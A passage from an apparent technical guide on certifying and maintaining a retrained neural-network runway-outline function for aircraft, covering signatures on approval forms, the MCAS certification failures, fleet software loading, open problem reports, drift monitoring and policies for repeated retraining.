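Here "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. In a toy example with $n = 3233$, $e = 17$ and $d = 2753$, a hash of 65 has the signature 588. Anyone can calculate $588^{17} \bmod 3233$, get 65 and compare it with the hash of the file they received. If someone has changed a single weight, the two will not match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and real systems add further safeguards.

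This check is very useful when the applicant sends weights to an airline, because it lets the aircraft or the loading equipment automatically reject a corrupted or forged file, which a DER's signature on a form doesn't allow. But the version 1.1 weights would pass the check despite their low-sun errors, and so would weights trained on badly drawn outlines.

A DER's signature records a qualified person's judgement that the listed data complies with the listed rules. If the DER signed without reading the data, that judgement is worthless even though the signature is genuine. A cryptographic signature involves no judgement, and its value depends on whether the company has kept the private key secret. The FAA allows some DERs to sign Form 8110-3 electronically, which can help show who signed the form but not how carefully they read the data.

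The applicant should use both signatures and connect them by listing the full hash of the weights in the Software Configuration Index that the DER reviews. An engineer could then confirm that the file on an aircraft is the one named in the approved data, though neither signature measures how the network behaves.

### How the change to MCAS got through

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of a change receiving delegated approval without the right people understanding its effect. A flight-control function called MCAS moved the aircraft's horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

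Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed a condition based on g-force, so one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the increase. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents submitted to the FAA. Separate groups had received fragments of information about it. The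 panel thought the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had fully understood the function.

According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew this and did not report it to the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees with such authority had perceived undue pressure.

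Better configuration management would probably not have prevented the accidents. A change log can accurately record the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the software moved the stabilizer as its requirements specified. The people judging the function lacked an up-to-date assessment of the whole of it. For version 1.1, the nearest equivalent to that assessment is the comparison by operating condition. If the DER receives the hashes and the overall score of 98.5% while the low-sun results stay with the training team, the DER could sign in good faith without knowing what the change does. The runway function is much less dangerous because it doesn't steer the aircraft, but its changes are harder to see, because the new weights give a reader no clue as clear as the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 in the MCAS documents.

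There is still a good case for delegation. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) counted more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers in the US industry and accepted that FAA employees could not oversee all of it. One manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Designees may also know a new technology better than the agency's staff do. The FAA could have made every MCAS decision itself and still missed the danger if it had received the same fragmented information.

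That defence is sound on numbers and expertise, but the House committee's findings show that a designee can have the right information and still not pass it on. After the accidents, Congress kept delegation and added the protections for unit members. For a retrained model, the applicant should also give the designee and the FAA the same full comparison, including the worst results.

### What a form for version 1.1 could honestly contain

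Suppose the FAA keeps the decision on the network's performance and delegates the review of the configuration records and the flight program. The DER's form might then look like this, with invented document numbers:

| Block | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Date; aircraft make and model; "Airplane"; name of applicant |
| 6–7, approved data | RWY-SCI Rev B, dated: Software Configuration Index for version 1.1, including the full hash of the weights |
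| | RWY-CIA Rev A, dated: Change Impact Analysis for the flight program, timing and memory |
| 6–7, other data | FAA APPROVAL REQUIRED: RWY-SVR Rev A, verification results for the network's outlines; RWY-SAS Rev A, Software Accomplishment Summary |
| 8 | Supports a major change to Level C software, with the project number. The network is retrained with 10,000 added snow images. The development process is not complete until the FAA approves the accomplishment summary. |
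| 9 | 14 CFR 25.1301 and 25.1309, with exact paragraphs and amendment levels, for the software aspects of the approved data only |
| 10 | Approve these data |
| 11–13 | DER's name and signature; designation number; systems and equipment |

This document would be useful because it identifies the weights exactly and records that an authorized engineer accepted the evidence that the flight program still runs correctly with them. It does not cover whether the outlines are good enough, and the entry marked "FAA APPROVAL REQUIRED" keeps a reader from assuming that it does.

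The DER would have to tell the FAA project office about the low-sun results, even though they are outside the approval, because the FAA requires DERs to report relevant data that they know of but did not approve. If the PSAC set a pass mark of 95% for every condition, version 1.1 would fail in low sun with 92.5%. The FAA should then refuse the change, even though every entry on the DER's form was true.

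## Releasing the model and handling repeated retraining

Suppose the applicant adds low-sun images, trains version 1.2, meets every pass mark on new test images and gets the change approved. Version 1.2 is now part of the approved design, but fifty aircraft still carry version 1.0. The airlines and their maintenance staff do most of the remaining work.

### Getting the right file into the right aircraft

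The new weights need a new part number. CASA's *Software configuration management* (2022), guidance from Australia's aviation authority, bases configuration control on the part number, which changes with any variation in the code. An industry guide listed in GlobalSpec's *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* (2022) adds that staff can read the software's number electronically on the aircraft and that new software doesn't change the hardware's number. A mechanic therefore can't tell from a display unit's label which weights it contains.

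The current US guidance for airlines is the FAA's *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2023). A 2022 draft of that circular describes the following steps. The design holder announces the change in a service bulletin or service letter. An airline that receives the file electronically checks its digital signature. Staff may then stage the file, which means copying it to a server on the aircraft without changing the software in use. They then load it into the target unit. After every load, they compare what is installed with the approved configuration for that particular aircraft. The draft also recommends periodic checks.

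In AC 20-115D, the FAA also asks for equipment safeguards against corrupt or partial loads, a part number that staff can verify after loading, and protection against accidentally enabling the loading function in flight. A partial load of network weights could be especially hard to notice. If the transfer stopped halfway, the file could hold the first half of version 1.2 and the second half of version 1.0. It would have the right size, every number in it would look plausible, and the program would draw outlines using a network that nobody had trained or tested. If the part number were at the start of the file, it would still be the one for version 1.2. The aircraft's computer should therefore calculate the checksum over the whole file after loading, and report the part number only if the checksum matches.

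Spare and repaired units can also carry the wrong software version. In its draft, the FAA warns against assuming that a preloaded unit is correct, because nobody can be sure which aircraft it will go into. CASA notes that a repair shop may automatically load the latest version, so the airline has to specify the version it wants.

Staff then record the software load in the aircraft's maintenance records. CASA considers an installation record meaningless unless it also identifies the unit that received the software, and it does not accept part numbers entered in a note field that staff cannot readily search.

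### Flying two versions at once

An airline can't update fifty aircraft overnight. According to CASA, operators usually authorise both the old and the new software during a modification programme and withdraw the old version when the programme ends.

In the meantime, pilots may move between versions without noticing. Version 1.2 finds runways in snow and version 1.0 often doesn't, but the display looks the same. A pilot who has learned to trust the outline in an aircraft with version 1.2 could fly one with version 1.0 the next morning. CASA says that software changes that affect the interface may require crew training and new manuals. Retraining the model doesn't change the interface, so an airline could easily decide that its crews don't need to know. The safest course is to keep any warning about snow in force for the whole fleet until every aircraft has version 1.2.

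The fleet-wide rate can also be misleading when aircraft run different versions. Suppose the position-based monitor removes the outline on 3% of approaches with version 1.0 and 1% with version 1.2. With ten of 50 aircraft updated, the fleet's rate is 2.6%. With forty updated, it should be 1.4%. If version 1.2 has meanwhile worsened to 1.5%, the fleet's rate will be 1.8%, which still looks like an improvement on 2.6%. The airline therefore has to track the rate for each version separately.

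Wrong software versions were already causing expense before anyone proposed neural networks for aircraft. In Aviation Today's *Field Loadable Software* (2010), an executive at Teledyne Controls described flights that were delayed or turned back because the aircraft were not running the right software. His company sold loading tools, but the problem he described is believable.

### When a wrong outline is a defect

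Every version of the runway network will draw some bad outlines, and the applicant accepted a certain rate of them when it set the pass marks. The team needs a rule for deciding which ones deserve a problem report. A reasonable rule would open one in any of these cases:

- The network did not cause the error. Engineers can replay the recorded image on a reference computer, and if the outline there is different, they should suspect the load, the program or the hardware.
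- The safety assessment does not tolerate that kind of error, such as an outline around a taxiway.
- Errors in one operating condition exceed the agreed rate.
- Errors cluster in a way that chance is unlikely to explain.

For the last two, suppose the pass mark in low sun is 95%, and reviewers check one outline from each of 100 low-sun approaches. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, they would find ten or more bad outlines only about 3% of the time. Ten bad outlines would therefore be good grounds for a report, but six would not.

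Clusters matter because a frozen model repeats itself. Suppose the accepted error rate is 1% overall, and version 1.2 fails on 6 of 20 approaches to one runway. If errors were scattered at random, the chance of at least that many would be about

$$\binom{20}{6}(0.01)^6(0.99)^{14} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

Even an airline that searched 500 runways for such a pattern would be very unlikely to find one by chance. The fleet's average could stay below 1% while the crews who fly to that runway every day keep seeing the same bad outline.

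The team should log isolated errors within the accepted rate, but it doesn't need a separate problem report for each. Version 1.1 made 300 errors on its 20,000 test images, and 300 reports would have made the low-sun pattern hard to spot.

### Open problem reports at approval

A problem report that the team has not closed by approval is an open problem report. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), AC 20-189, and EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) give nearly the same guidance. Both apply to systems that could contribute to a major or worse failure, including the runway function. The FAA lists AC 20-189 and its companion, *Best Practices for Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), as active, and EASA's text is still in its online rules.

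The applicant must put each report in the highest class that fits:

| Class | Meaning | Possible runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major or worse failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | Version 1.1's errors in low sun |
| Functional | Affects the function, with less serious results | The outline flickers while the runway is still far away |
| Process | The team departed from its process, with no possible effect on safety or function | A planned data review took place late and found nothing |
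| Life-cycle data | A fault in the data or documents only | A wrong date in a training record |

EASA warns that a problem report does not belong in the process class if a process failure left a requirement incompletely verified, because the possible effect is unknown. For example, an applicant who forgot to test in low sun could not classify the omission as a process problem.

The applicant should resolve a significant problem before approval unless it is sufficiently mitigated or justified. An applicant that still wants to release version 1.1 might program the display to hide the outline whenever the sun is low ahead. That could be a legitimate mitigation, but it would change the flight program and the operating conditions, so under the runway PSAC it would first need the authority's agreement.

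For significant and functional reports, the FAA also expects the applicant to determine the underlying technical cause. In ordinary code, the cause is often a particular line. For the low-sun errors, the team could test its suspicion about the snow images by training five networks with them and five without. If the images had no effect, the chance that all five networks trained with them would do worse in low sun than all five trained without them would be 1 in 252. Such a result would identify the data responsible, but it would not explain how the network came to confuse glare with snow.

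Problems that appear after approval go through the same process. To close the original report about snow, the team needs to test version 1.2 on images other than the ones attached to the report. Version 1.2 was probably trained on the attached images, so a good result on them would prove little. The team should also keep the report open against version 1.0 for as long as any aircraft carries that version.

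### Drift without a change

A frozen model can perform worse even when every file on the aircraft is exactly the approved one. The simplest reason is a change in the mix of conditions. If $s_c$ is the share of approaches in condition $c$ and $e_c$ is the error rate there, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_c s_c e_c$$

Suppose version 1.2 fails on 4% of approaches in low sun and 1% of all others. If 5% of approaches are in low sun, the overall failure rate is 1.15%. If the airline adds winter routes to northern airports and the share of low-sun approaches rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 1.9%, even though the rate in each condition is unchanged.

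Operating conditions can also change, for example when an airport installs edge lights of a different colour or a camera's window slowly becomes scratched. EASA warns in its 2026 paper for other authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality. No objective in Table A-8 detects such changes, because the objectives concern items under configuration control, which do not include the runway lights.

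The applicant would need to monitor performance in service. The position-based monitor already provides one measure, the share of approaches on which it removes the outline. At 200 approaches a day and a normal rate of 1%, the fleet should see about 60 removals in 30 days, with a standard deviation of nearly 8. If the rate doubled, there would be about 120, far more than chance would explain. A doubling at a single airport with two approaches a day would be much harder to detect, because it would raise the expected number only from 0.6 to 1.2 a month.

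The monitor misses errors smaller than its own uncertainty, so people should also mark the true outline on a random sample of recordings. Comparing the brightness and contrast of recent images with those of the training images could reveal a scratched window before the outlines get worse. An unusual image can still get a good outline, so a change in the images is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish a defect. All these measures should be broken down by version, aircraft and airport.

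### Three policies for repeated retraining

Monitoring will keep revealing reasons to retrain the model. An applicant who expects to retrain four times a year can seek approval for every version, group the changes into fewer releases, or try to agree in advance on a set of changes that need no individual approval.

Approving every version is straightforward and lets the authority see all the evidence each time. But the repeated cost may tempt the applicant to leave known problems unfixed.

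The main drawback of grouping changes to a network into one release is that crews live with known errors for longer. In hand-written code, grouping ten edits also makes it harder to work out which one caused a new fault. That matters less for a network, since retraining changes practically all the weights whether the team adds 1,000 images or 10,000.

#### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

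The third policy already exists for medical devices. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its submission for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

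According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, planned changes must be specific and verifiable and stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer must also state how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they go to every device or only some. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised these plans through all three of its main routes to market for devices.

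No aviation authority appears to have accepted an equivalent for a trained model. The retraining clause in the runway PSAC uses the same idea of fixing the method beforehand, but each version still needs approval. The closest thing in aviation is probably user-modifiable software, which an airline may alter within approved limits without further review. CASA's example is customised display screens. Those limits work because engineers can define in advance everything the airline can change. Nobody can define in advance how a new set of weights will behave, although a good monitor could at least limit the outlines that reach the display.

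Such a plan would need to protect against gradual decline. If each version were allowed to be 0.3 percentage points worse in low sun than its predecessor, performance could fall by 2.4 points over eight updates without any version failing its comparison. The pass marks should therefore be absolute, and the team should compare each version with both the one originally approved and the one in service.

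Repeated retraining also increases the chance that an inadequate model will pass by luck. A model that fails on exactly 1% of snow cases has a 5% chance of passing 299 of them without a failure. If the applicant tested twenty such models over five years, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. This can happen under any of the policies, but under a predetermined plan no outside reviewer would look at the result before release.

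### A year of the runway function

Suppose the team needs four weeks to label new images, one to train the model and two to test it. Approval takes another eight weeks, and loading the model onto the fleet takes six. Each release then takes 21 weeks, but quarterly retraining starts a new one every 13 weeks.

| Stage | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Mark images | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 14–17 |
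| Train | Week 5 | Week 18 |
| Test and compare | Weeks 6–7 | Weeks 19–20 |
| Approval | Weeks 8–15 | Weeks 21–28 |
| Load the fleet | Weeks 16–21 | Weeks 29–34 |

The team would be testing the second version while the airline was still loading the first, so the team would have to compare the second version with the two already in service. It would also have almost no experience of the first version in flight. Once the cycle was established, the fleet would carry mixed versions for 24 weeks a year.

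A predetermined plan might replace the eight weeks of approval with a one-week internal review. The cycle would then take 14 weeks, which nearly fits the retraining interval, but the fleet would run mixed model versions for just as long.

| Work | Approve every version | One release a year | Predetermined plan (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark new images and put them in a baseline | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
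| Train and try candidates on development images | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Final test in every operating condition | 4 times | Once | 4 times |
| Compare with the version in service | 4 times | Once | 4 times, and with the original |
| Check the program, timing, memory and weight limits | 4 times | Once | 4 times |
| Review open problem reports | 4 times | Once | 4 times |
| Classify the change and get the data approved | 4 times | Once | Only if a change falls outside the plan |
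| Issue a part number and service bulletin | 4 times | Once | 4 times |
| Load and verify fifty aircraft | 200 loads | 50 loads | 200 loads |

A shortage of test images from rare conditions may limit the schedule more than paperwork does. The fleet flies 73,000 approaches a year. If 2% of them are in snow, there are 1,460 snow approaches, nearly all in winter. Four tests, each with 299 new cases, would use 1,196 of them, or 82%, leaving few for training. One test would use about 20%. An independent tester who told the developers only "pass" or "fail" could perhaps reuse a test set for a few cycles, since the developers would learn very little about the images.

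For the runway function, one release a year is the best choice at present. The team could collect snow images until March, finish testing in June, get approval by the end of August and load the fleet before the next winter. The quarterly training runs would still help find problems early. The airline should not wait for the annual release to deal with a dangerous fault, so it needs a procedure for switching off the outline or going back to an earlier approved version that doesn't have the fault.

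### Learning in flight

The retraining cycle is shortest when a model learns on the aircraft. If the runway network updated itself after every approach, the fleet would produce 200 new sets of weights a day. An aircraft's weights would differ from the baseline after its first flight, and their checksum would no longer match any released file. Since normal learning would also cause a mismatch, staff could not use the checksum to detect corruption.

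A year's versions, at 200 megabytes each, would take up about 15 terabytes, so storage would not be the main obstacle. Five computers could test each day's new versions on the 20,000 stored images, but the aircraft might fly its next approach before the results arrived. If it waited for them, the model would in effect be a frozen one with very frequent updates. Someone would also have to supply correct outlines for the new images, because a network that learned from its own outlines could reinforce its mistakes.

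An applicant could put the starting weights, the learning program and the limits on its output in a baseline. But the weights that produced a particular outline would still be outside the baseline, and nobody would have approved them.

The FAA leaves models that keep learning in operation to research, EASA would not initially allow them, and the first issue of ED-324 excludes them. Reinforcement learning, which EASA's latest proposed concept paper includes, is a separate matter because a team can use it to train a model on the ground and then freeze the model.

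### Proposals for continuous assurance

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) describes how assurance could continue after release. It combines EASA's W-shaped process with DevOps, the software industry's practice of joining development and operation in a continuous loop. The team would use information from service to re-evaluate the model and, where necessary, its requirements. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, acknowledge that hardware can't be updated in the same way and that fitting the full loop into aviation is still a research problem. They also note that two earlier reports by EASA and Daedalean left changes after certification for future work.

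*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) uses existing standards and expert interviews to propose a framework that includes drift detection and oversight of retraining. It finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators. The FAA-related report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* examines run-time assurance and recommends new standards, new certification processes and more research on real-time monitoring.

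All three are proposals or research, and none reports that an authority has approved a regularly retrained model for an aircraft. The FDA's authorised plans, however, show that a regulator can approve bounded changes in advance. An aviation applicant could cite them as a precedent for the idea, but would still have to show that its tests can catch a bad version before it reaches the fleet.
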